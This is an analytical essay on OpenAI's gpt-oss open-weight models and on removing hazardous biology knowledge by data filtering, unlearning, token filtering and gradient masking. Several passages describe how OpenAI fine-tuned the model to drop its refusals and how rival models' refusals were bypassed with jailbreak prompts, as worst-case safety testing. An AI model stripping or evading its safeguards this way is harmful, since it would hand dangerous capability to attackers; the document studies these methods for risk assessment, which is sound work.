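On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, after filtering weapons-related text out of their pretraining data. Before the release, it also retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology, to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model fell below its High threshold and added little to what people could already do with other open models. The tests are fairly good evidence of what the model could do, but very weak evidence of whether the filtering worked.

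### The models and their training data

The larger model has about 117 billion parameters and can run on a single AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller has 21 billion and needs 16 gigabytes. Both are text-only reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that the company needed to run more safety tests before releasing them, according to Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

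OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science, code and general knowledge. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company removed harmful material from this data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters from its older model GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

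Halving a dataset, which developers call downsampling, is much less precise than filtering because it removes documents from across a whole subject. If OpenAI kept a random half of the documents, a fact found in only one of them had a 50% chance of disappearing, but a fact found in five had only about a 3% chance. Downsampling would therefore mostly remove rare facts, and the model could still learn some of those from other parts of the training data.

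### OpenAI as the attacker

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker might and measured the result, a method it called malicious fine-tuning. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues argue that refusal rates don't measure the risk from a determined attacker, who would modify the model before using it.

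OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on one. OpenAI used its best training methods, which few real attackers could match. Some of its biology data also took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have.

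OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. It first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. It then trained the model to search the web while reasoning and to answer biology questions from public and internal collections. Early experiments showed the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI used o3 to insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

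OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It made substantial changes, including adding training data on faulty protocols and a new test of troubleshooting. But the review was narrow. According to METR (2025), OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve what METR published. OpenAI asked METR to remove one passage, a comparison with an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

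### The scores

OpenAI's main results came from four tests:

- The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions on details that people usually learn from colleagues or at the bench. They cover all five stages of creating a biological threat.
- The long-form test, which OpenAI built with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, asks for written answers about the same five stages.
- ProtocolQA describes a published laboratory procedure containing a serious error, and asks how to fix it.
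- TroubleshootingBench poses similar problems using 52 procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work and that nobody can look up online.

The table gives the scores, and Paper Notes' summary of the study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, lists them in full. The three rival open models ran without web browsing or malicious fine-tuning.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
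|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, default | 68.0% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Refusals removed | 67.0% | 62.5% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4% | 66.9% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 75.7% | 71.5% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7% | 74.4% | 23.8% | 18.4% |
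| Kimi K2 | 74.6% | 66.6% | 15.4% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8% | 76.8% | 22.1% | 16.7% |
| Human expert mark | 80% | about 20% | 54% | 36.4% |

The long-form column shows why OpenAI distrusted refusal rates. The default model scored zero because it refused every question, but it scored 62.5% after the team trained it not to refuse. Removing refusals made little difference on the other tests because their questions are mostly harmless and the default model already answered them.

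Browsing accounted for most of the gain on tacit knowledge, 8.4 points. The specialised biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points on each test. OpenAI also tried having many copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and taking the most common answer, but this didn't help.

SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and some three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and had people red-team it. It judged the model less reliable than o3 overall, with less depth.

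### Did gpt-oss reach the High threshold?

OpenAI asked two questions before the release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology, the threshold for meaningful help to novices. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that an attacker could not.

The argument depended heavily on o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. The retrained model scored below o3 on all four tests in the table. The text of the study gives it a one-point lead on tacit knowledge, but the model card agrees with the table, and the difference is too small to matter. The retrained model also scored far below the expert marks for finding errors in protocols. These results are more informative than those from the long-form test, where every model far exceeded the expert mark once it stopped refusing.

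ProtocolQA was especially important because, as METR points out, it was the only one of four earlier biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. A model that passed it might have reached OpenAI's threshold for dangerous capability. One outside reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test provided the same evidence about safety.

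METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them or the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can see that gpt-oss did worse than o3 but can't check how far either model was from the High threshold.

In the same month that it released gpt-oss, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a High rating as a precaution, although SecureBio had found GPT-5 about as capable in biology as o3. A precautionary rating causes fairly little disruption for a served model, because the company can add classifiers and keep offering it. For an open-weight model, it would probably have meant cancelling the release. SecureBio noticed that gpt-oss was less reliable, which may justify treating the two models differently. Even so, OpenAI did not apply the same precaution to gpt-oss, whose weights it could not withdraw after release.

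### Did it advance what open models could do?

The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI again answered no, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the testing, and their scores strengthened the case for release.

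The clearest exception is TroubleshootingBench, where the default gpt-oss model scored 23.0% and the best rival scored 18.4%. Wallace and colleagues report that its lead over all three rivals was statistically significant. Of the tests of practical laboratory knowledge, this is also the one a model is least likely to have seen in training. But OpenAI hadn't retrained the rival models or given them browsing, so their worst-case scores would probably have been higher. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

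Models with equal scores don't necessarily pose equal risk, either. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger than gpt-oss-120b and much harder to run and retrain. A model with similar knowledge that runs on a single chip makes that knowledge available to more people. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use could matter and that their comparison doesn't account for it.

### What the tests reveal about filtering

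To measure the effect of its filters, OpenAI would have needed to train a second version of a model without them, as Anthropic and EleutherAI had done. For gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, this would have cost about $6 million at $3 an hour. gpt-oss-20b took slightly more than a tenth as many chip-hours, so an unfiltered version would have cost well under $1 million, less than the budget OpenAI assumed for its hypothetical attacker.

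Wallace and colleagues used o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models, as a rough substitute for gpt-oss without this filtering. The two models score about the same on general science and mathematics, and OpenAI fine-tuned them by a similar process. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini, so the researchers expected it to do better on biology. It did no better after they removed its refusals in the same way. They write that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

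This is weak evidence against filtering because the two models differ in many ways besides their biology data. For example, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of general facts, compared with 23.4% for o4-mini. Since gpt-oss-120b knows less in general but does about as well as o4-mini in biology, it doesn't seem to have lost much biology knowledge. But it may have reasoned its way to answers it didn't know.

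A more basic problem is that the comparison may not test the CBRN filters at all. Wallace and colleagues mention only that o4-mini lacked the downsampling. If its training data had passed through the same filters, both models were missing the same weapons text, and the result shows only that halving some biology datasets made little difference. That would not be surprising, because many facts appear in more than one document.

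Two of OpenAI's four tests measure a model's ability to fix ordinary laboratory procedures, which a filter aimed at weapons text should barely affect. The other two concern the creation of biological threats, and the results there suggest that the filters may have had some effect. With its refusals removed but no browsing, gpt-oss scored lower than all three rivals on the long-form test (62.5%, against 66.6% to 76.8%) and slightly lower on tacit knowledge. It came second and first on the two protocol tests. A working filter would produce this pattern, but so could many other differences between the models. The team also used a different method, jailbreak prompts, to get past the rivals' refusals. The pattern is worth investigating further, but it doesn't prove that the filters worked.

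OpenAI could have tested the filters more directly by training the model on the documents they had removed. O'Brien's team did something close to this when it retrained its filtered models on the forget set. Wallace and colleagues concede that further pretraining on the filtered documents might have raised the scores more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that a model can already sometimes produce, so it is a poor way to teach missing facts. The omission matters if the filters had removed a lot of knowledge, because OpenAI's worst case then left out the attack most likely to restore it. It hardly matters if the filters had removed little, though in that case they provided little protection.

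Wallace and colleagues draw a more reassuring conclusion from the o4-mini comparison. They suggest that if halving the biology data did so little harm, attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. That is reasonable for ordinary biology, but it doesn't follow for the weapons text, which the comparison may never have tested.

A model that can search the web may also find information that the filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model without the background knowledge may also search less well. Nobody has properly measured the difference on realistic tasks.

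OpenAI also published very little about its filters. O'Brien and colleagues complain that some developers report filtering for safety but none describe their methods, and they give the gpt-oss model card as an example. OpenAI did not disclose how many documents it removed, how it recognised them, or how often the filters were wrong. Without those details, a weak result could mean that filtering doesn't work on a model of this size, or that these filters missed most of the documents they were meant to remove. O'Brien's team published the share of documents that each of its filters removed, and a similar figure from OpenAI would probably not help an attacker.

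### A comparison that moves

Comparing a model with other open models is reasonable, because withholding it protects nobody if an equally capable one is already free to download, and deprives people of its benefits. But when developers use this argument repeatedly, small increases in capability can add up, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, whoever makes it. If each new open model scored three points higher on TroubleshootingBench than the best one before it, no single release would be a significant advance, but starting from the retrained gpt-oss, the fourth new model would pass the expert mark.

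Wallace and colleagues warn about this, and say that developers should consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds. The baseline has already risen a long way. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* puts GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Open models might keep spreading the dual-use abilities of leading closed models within months unless safeguards improve, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Those abilities have also grown since o3. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four knowledge tests. A developer that asked OpenAI's second question today could answer no and release a model far more capable than gpt-oss.

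OpenAI has released at least one more set of open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard, which developers can use to classify content under their own rules. These are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, built on the same filtered pretraining data, so OpenAI didn't have to decide again what to remove. Cisco points out that anyone can still run them as chatbots. In spring 2026, users on OpenAI's forum were still asking for a general-purpose successor, in *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*. Such a model would be harder to release safely than gpt-oss was. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace, and that continuing to release models safely would probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for particular tasks.

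## How much legitimate biology is lost with the hazardous text?

In the published tests, filtering documents out of the training data reduced models' knowledge of ordinary biology little or not at all, while RMU, the standard unlearning method, removed most of their knowledge of introductory virology. But the filtering studies reported no separate virology scores, so some of the difference may come from what the researchers chose to measure.

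The table puts the results side by side. All the scores come from MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Method | Web documents removed | School or college biology | Virology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filter, chosen threshold | Not published | No significant drop (biology and chemistry together) | Not reported | No significant drop |
| EleutherAI's weak filter | 8.42% | Effect described as minor | Left out | 44.9% to 44.8% |
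| EleutherAI's strong filter | 8.42% | Effect described as minor | Left out | 44.9% to 43.2% |
| RMU on Zephyr-7B | None | 68.1% to 63.2% | 52.4% to 25.9% | 58.1% to 57.1% |
| RMU on Yi-34B | None | 88.9% to 84.0% | 57.2% to 22.3% | 72.6% to 70.6% |
| RMU on Mixtral-8x7B | None | 82.6% to 81.3% | 50.0% to 34.3% | 68.2% to 67.1% |
| OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss | Not published | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

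O'Brien and colleagues chart their school and college biology scores but give no figures for them in the text. They say that filtering and circuit breaking both had minor effects on general capabilities, which they measured with a group of tests that includes these two subjects. Their finding of no net loss applies only outside biology.

### RMU and introductory virology

RMU did little harm to the models' general biology knowledge. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B each got seven fewer of MMLU's 144 college biology questions right, and Mixtral got two fewer. Any one of these drops could be chance, but since all three models did worse, the loss was probably real but small.

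In virology, by contrast, the share of answers Zephyr-7B knew, corrected for lucky guesses, fell from about 37% to about 1%, and Mixtral's fell from 33% to 12%. Yi-34B ended up scoring slightly below chance. Li and colleagues describe the lost knowledge as introductory virology and concede that their method "unlearns too much". They attribute this to the retain set, which consists of Wikipedia articles on all subjects and so gives the training little information about the boundary between hazardous and ordinary virology.

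The three older unlearning methods in the same comparison lowered Zephyr-7B's college biology score by 14 to 22 points and its virology score by 12 to 15 points, and they left much more of the hazardous knowledge in place than RMU did. Of the four methods, RMU therefore did the least damage to general biology but the most to virology.

The same thing happened in subjects unrelated to weapons. When Li's team used an earlier version of the method to make Zephyr-7B unlearn physics, its mathematics score fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%. When they made it unlearn international and professional law, its jurisprudence score fell from 71.3% to 32.4%, although they had been trying to preserve that subject. The model seems to have lost more knowledge in subjects closer to the one it unlearned, and virology is about as close to the biological weapons material as jurisprudence is to law.

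### What the filters threw away

A document filter can discard harmless text along with the hazardous text, so the model never learns from either. It doesn't damage what the model has already learned.

EleutherAI's strong filter rejected about 34.5 million web documents. If Llama 3.3 classified correctly when it labeled only about 11% of flagged documents hazardous, roughly 31 million of those were harmless. The true number may be higher, because O'Brien and colleagues instructed Llama to label borderline documents as hazardous and to lean toward that label for technical text about COVID. Some of the "hazardous" documents were probably ordinary pandemic research.

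The blocklist contains many terms that people use when fighting disease. A random sample of 100 terms includes "virological surveillance", "memory B cells", "antimicrobial surfaces" and "elvitegravir", an HIV drug. A paper on how a vaccine affects memory B cells could easily contain two such terms.

The weak filter's classifier made mistakes too. O'Brien and colleagues published twelve randomly chosen documents that it removed, two from each of six sources. Seven are ordinary biology or medicine:

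- a review of whether infections help cause Crohn's disease
- a study of gene regulation in hepatitis B patients
- a summary of research on lung transplant rejection
- a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics
- a question about a common error in sequencing single cells
- a question about proteins and the progression of prostate cancer
- a question about modifying amoxicillin to work against resistant bacteria

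Four more documents have nothing to do with biology. They include a set of French translation exercises, which probably confused a classifier trained only on English. The last is a popular article about the world's deadliest viruses. None of the twelve is about weapons, which supports the team's own view that its filters probably have high false-positive rates. But twelve documents are too few to estimate an error rate, and taking two from each source gives small sources too much weight.

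The losses were heaviest among scientific papers. The strong filter removed 9.36% of the documents in the last phase of training, or about 8.3 million. If it flagged web pages at the same rate as before, about 1.7 million of these were web pages. Most of the rest must have been academic papers, since O'Brien and colleagues report that web pages and academic papers supplied the vast majority. On that rough estimate, the model lost about a fifth of its 31 million academic documents.

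Overfiltering could seriously damage a model's specialist knowledge while barely lowering its score on an introductory college biology exam. Thousands of textbooks, lecture notes and web pages repeat the facts in such an exam, and most of those pages contain no blocked terms. But a specialist finding about a virus may appear in only a handful of papers, nearly all of which use blocked terms, so the filter is likely to remove every copy.

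### Which losses count

To measure how much legitimate knowledge was lost to filtering, O'Brien and colleagues divided MMLU's 57 subjects into groups. They used 53 as a test of knowledge outside biology, and high-school and college biology as a test of the benign biology they wanted to keep. They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because those subjects overlap with the questions in WMDP-Bio.

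The later study had a good reason not to count missing virology knowledge as a loss. If two exams cover much the same material, a model can't fail one and pass the other, and it would be odd to count the same missing fact as both a success and a failure. But this rule also leaves out losses that matter to virologists. Li and colleagues instead reported virology as something an unlearned model should have kept, and treated its disappearance as a fault in RMU. Under the later study's rule, RMU's biology loss would have appeared to be between one and five points, not between 16 and 35.

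The overall MMLU score includes virology and medical genetics, but it is far too broad to show how filtering affected them. If a model scored 45% in all four biology subjects (about what EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored on MMLU as a whole) and filtering reduced it to guessing in those subjects, its overall score would drop by little more than one point. The scores of EleutherAI's models varied by about that much for no clear reason. A filter that used the classifier in both phases removed less web text than the weak filter, yet the model trained with it scored 43.9%, compared with 44.8% for the weak-filter model. The weak-filter model's almost unchanged score is therefore reassuring about MMLU as a whole but provides very little evidence about biology.

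Anthropic's result has related weaknesses. Chen and colleagues found that performance fell most in chemistry and biology when the filter was too aggressive, which is good evidence that their science test could detect a large loss. They don't say how small a loss it could detect, or which MMLU subjects they used. If they used high-school and college biology and chemistry, the test had about 750 questions, and each model's score would have a standard error of nearly two points. A drop in ordinary science as large as the 2.9-point drop in weapons knowledge could then be hard to distinguish from chance, although giving both models the same questions would make the comparison more precise.

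The team in the Anthropic study also used MMLU's chemistry and biology questions both to compare classifiers and to check whether filtering had harmed the model. This favours a filter that spares the kind of science found in MMLU, regardless of how much specialist literature it removes.

Both teams also replaced the text they removed, and EleutherAI's weak filter kept the proportion of scientific text about the same. Replacing the text is the right way to isolate the effect of the hazardous documents. But a company that already trains on nearly all the good scientific writing it can find would have no text of similar quality to put back, so its model might lose more legitimate biology than these experiments suggest.

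Finally, exam questions at this level test little of what research requires. Knowing how cells divide doesn't help a model work out why a vaccine protects children better than the elderly, or whether a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases has a common source. Anthropic's and EleutherAI's models were also fairly weak to begin with. A leading model might lose much more specialist virology because it would otherwise know more.

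### Good health scores without a comparison

OpenAI's gpt-oss models might suggest that a filtered model can still be very useful in medicine. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 57.6% on HealthBench, which tests models on realistic conversations with patients and health professionals. According to OpenAI, it nearly matched o3, then one of the company's best closed models, and clearly beat GPT-4o, o1 and o4-mini.

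The 57.6% score for gpt-oss shows that filtering out weapons text need not ruin a model for medical use. It doesn't show whether the filter lowered the score, or by how much, because OpenAI reported no unfiltered version of gpt-oss. Such a version might have scored the same or higher (62%, for example). Comparing gpt-oss with GPT-4o doesn't settle this either, because OpenAI used the same filters for both models.

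HealthBench is also a poor measure of how much legitimate biology is lost. A good answer to a worried parent depends on common medical knowledge, sensible advice and a clear explanation, little of which would be in the documents that a weapons filter targets. The score also depends on more than stored knowledge, since gpt-oss-120b scored 53.0% when it reasoned briefly and 57.6% when it reasoned at length. The model's fairly good results at troubleshooting laboratory protocols are more relevant and suggest that ordinary laboratory skills survived, but the same comparison is missing.

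### The case for accepting the cost

Defenders of filtering can point out that no one has measured a large loss from it, and that some of the removed knowledge has little value to the public. Li and colleagues argue that most knowledge about breaking into computers is also useful for protecting them, whereas a model could forget the history of biological weapons programmes without becoming much worse at developing vaccines or treatments. But they chose not to make the model unlearn chemical weapons knowledge, because they were less sure that the benefit would exceed the damage to its general abilities.

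The people most affected by filtering are also best able to work around it. A virologist can consult colleagues, journals and a library. Filtered models can still use text in the prompt, so a scientist who supplies the right paper may lose little. A laboratory can also fine-tune an open model on virology papers more easily than an attacker could, because it has experts to choose the papers and no need for secrecy.

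Much of the overfiltering looks avoidable. EleutherAI's extra-weak filter got more than half the benefit on the cloze version of the exam while removing about a ninth as many web documents as the strong filter. O'Brien and colleagues consider better classification a tractable engineering problem. Removing passages or detachable parts of a model, instead of whole documents, might reduce the waste further.

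### The case that defenders of public health pay

The strongest objection to filtering is that it removes much of the knowledge needed to respond to natural outbreaks, which happen every year. This includes how viruses spread, how they escape immunity, and how laboratories grow and study them. Li and colleagues accept that removing WMDP knowledge could make models less useful for defensive work. Nearly a fifth of the questions in WMDP-Bio are about viral vectors, which they acknowledge have significant benefits in gene therapy, yet a lower score on these questions counts as an improvement in safety. Li and colleagues think the public gains little from wide access to this information, but a patient group or a small biotechnology company might disagree.

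Supplying papers in the prompt is only a partial remedy, because a scientist has to know which papers to supply. A research assistant is most useful when it mentions a finding the scientist hadn't thought to look for, and a filtered model can't do that for findings missing from its training data. The scientist may also not notice the gap, because the model may give a poor answer that sounds as confident as its other answers. When a classifier blocks a question, by contrast, the scientist sees a refusal and can go elsewhere.

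Filtering also affects some users more than others. A company that serves a closed model can give approved researchers an unfiltered version, if it is willing to pay for one. With open weights, everyone gets the same filtered model. OpenAI argues that open models could be especially valuable in global health, where money and privacy are often constraints. Many of the clinics and laboratories facing these constraints are in countries where infectious disease is a leading cause of death, and they are the least likely to have the staff and chips to retrain a model.

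These arguments partly depend on how hard it is to restore the filtered knowledge. If a modest amount of fine-tuning is enough, filtering does little harm to public health laboratories but also gives little protection against a capable attacker. If restoring the knowledge is hard, filtering hinders both the laboratories and the attacker. A developer needs evidence that attackers and other users differ in their skills, data or access before it can fairly claim that filtering seriously hinders attackers and only slightly inconveniences everyone else.

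The evidence so far favours narrow filters like the extra-weak one. The broader filters removed more documents, but a cautious labeller had considered most of the additional ones harmless.

### A test that could decide

The easiest useful test is to give MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions to EleutherAI's filtered and unfiltered models and report the two subjects separately. Both models are public, so this needs no new training. The two subjects have only 266 questions between them, so a difference of less than eight or nine points could be chance if the models' errors were independent. The test could still detect a collapse like the one RMU caused.

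A better test would use a stronger pair of models, alike except for the filter, and questions from people who develop vaccines, diagnose infections and investigate outbreaks. Biosecurity reviewers would remove any hazardous questions. The people who write the questions should have no part in building the filter, so that nobody could tune one to suit the other. To detect a three-point drop four times out of five, the exam would need about 4,400 questions if the models' errors were independent. It would need fewer if the models tended to miss the same questions, as they probably would. Each model should take the exam once from memory and once with access to a library of papers, which is closer to how scientists work.

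Exams can't show whether a loss matters in practice, so the last step would be a trial like those that measure uplift for attackers. Researchers would randomly assign working virologists and public health staff to the filtered or unfiltered model, without telling them which, and compare how quickly and accurately they completed realistic defensive tasks. If the filtered model did much worse on weapons-related questions but both groups of scientists did equally well, the loss would be hard to object to. But if the scientists' results also fell, the filter would be removing virology as a whole, and a developer would have to justify that openly.

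## Can hazardous knowledge be removed more precisely than by dropping documents?

A document filter keeps or removes a whole paper or web page, so it either leaves a hazardous passage in or throws out the harmless text around it. Since late 2025, researchers have published three more precise methods. Token filtering excludes individual words from training. Selective gradient masking steers hazardous knowledge into a small group of weights, which the developer then deletes. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) builds removable parts into the model, so one training run can serve users with different permissions. Each method had some advantage over document filtering in small models. But most tests used harmless stand-ins such as medicine or Spanish, and nobody has shown that any of the three keeps weapons knowledge out of a large model.

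### Hiding words from training

In 2019, Alec Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 had learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted French phrases. A model can evidently learn from short passages in documents about other subjects, and a document filter would keep most of those documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents.

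The experiment used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, because models small enough for its budget would contain too little of the latter for a test to detect any change. Biology was the related knowledge the models were meant to keep. Virology and immunology counted as medicine, so the experiment can't show whether a filter could remove the hazardous part of virology and keep the rest.

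They labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They took the features of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, and had Claude describe each one and pick out the medical ones, which left about 600. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. The label then spread to adjacent tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

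Running Gemma over the whole pretraining dataset would have cost too much, so the researchers used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. It combines a language model that reads forwards with one that reads backwards, because it may need the words on both sides to tell whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score was 0.894 against the automatic labels, which were imperfect.

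Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens. Loss masking leaves the token in the text, but training doesn't adjust the weights to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a blank placeholder, so the model can't use it as context for other words. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical terms from the words around them.

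Their data show that whole documents are too coarse a unit for precise filtering. About 77% of the documents, which came from a collection of educational web pages, contained at least some medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. Dropping them would discard as much non-medical text as medical text, and would still leave medical passages in many of the remaining documents.

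### A slowdown of 7,000 times

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured their loss, a number that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Raw losses are hard to interpret, so they converted them into a compute slowdown:

compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss

On medical articles, the slowdown for the largest models was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. This means the largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

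Token removal was clearly much stronger, but the figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. In this kind of training, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. The estimate of a 7,000-fold slowdown therefore relies on extending the trend for unfiltered models well below the smallest one in the series.

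The gap between the two methods was also smaller on medical exams. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, although token filtering lowered scores further on the US questions. The difference was clearer when the models wrote answers to common health questions. Token filtering made the answers ten times less correct according to the study's text, and up to twenty times according to a chart caption, while document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food, while a model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media.

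Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but did not visibly affect other sciences or the humanities. To compare the side effects of token and document filtering more fairly, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models while varying the share of text they filtered from 3% to 50%. Among models with the same loss on medical text, those trained with token filtering consistently predicted biology papers better than those trained with document filtering. This is the study's best evidence that token filtering is more precise, because the result doesn't depend on one choice of threshold.

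When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the extra filtering made the models somewhat worse at everything. When each classifier removed the same 20% of tokens, better classifiers made better filters, although Anthropic had earlier found that a better classifier could make a worse filter.

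Filtering was also much less effective when it started late. Models that trained on unfiltered text for the first 40% of the run had about a tenth of the slowdown of models trained on filtered text throughout. Filtering only the last phase of pretraining is therefore not a good way for a developer to save effort.

### Retraining and refusals

To test tamper resistance, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, while undoing loss masking took three times as much and undoing document filtering only 1.5 times as much. The RMU model began with by far the highest loss on medical text, but most of that gap disappeared within a couple of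 fine-tuning steps.

The result for document filtering is surprisingly weak, given that O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as resistant as earlier safeguards. The two teams used different subjects, attacks and measures of recovery. Medicine is also so common on the web that a document filter leaves a lot of it behind, which may have made the removed knowledge easier to recover.

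Larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining compute, whichever method the researchers used. RMU's resistance to retraining shrank fastest, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size.

Filtering out toxic text can backfire, so a model that knows no medicine might also be harder to train to refuse medical questions. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Loss masking led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

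Rathi and Radford suggest that models easily learn to refuse when they only have to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic writing is different because it consists mostly of words the model has seen in other contexts. Small models trained with token filtering were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. This is a drawback for dual-use science, because a developer could probably train such a model to refuse everything in the removed area, but probably not to refuse one specialty and help with another.

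### Putting hazardous knowledge where it can be deleted

Token filtering depends on a classifier finding the hazardous words. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to work even when the classifier misses some. It builds on gradient routing, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024. A gradient is the set of adjustments a training example would make to the model's weights. Gradient routing controls which weights each example can adjust, so that knowledge of one subject is concentrated in a known set of weights.

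Selective gradient masking reserves a few weights in every layer for the unwanted subject. In a test on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, that subject was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The method reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each word separately. The training rules depended on each article's label.

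| Training text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Active and updated | Active but not updated |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Switched off | Active and updated |
| No confident label | Active and updated | Active and updated |

The rule for biology articles keeps their content out of the main weights, and the rule for confidently labelled articles on other subjects trains the main weights to work without the reserved ones. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should remove the biology knowledge.

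Shilov and colleagues compared this with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an unfiltered model could have done as well with 95% less compute, a 20-fold slowdown. A penalty of 99% is about a 100-fold slowdown.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
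|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative penalties arise because the filters replaced the missing articles with more text on general subjects.

Gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Shilov and colleagues also found that, at any given level of knowledge in those subjects, their model had less biology knowledge than either filtered model. But their finished model lost far more medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the weakly filtered one. A developer mainly worried about losing useful science would have reason to prefer the weak filter, at least when the labels are as good as they were in this study.

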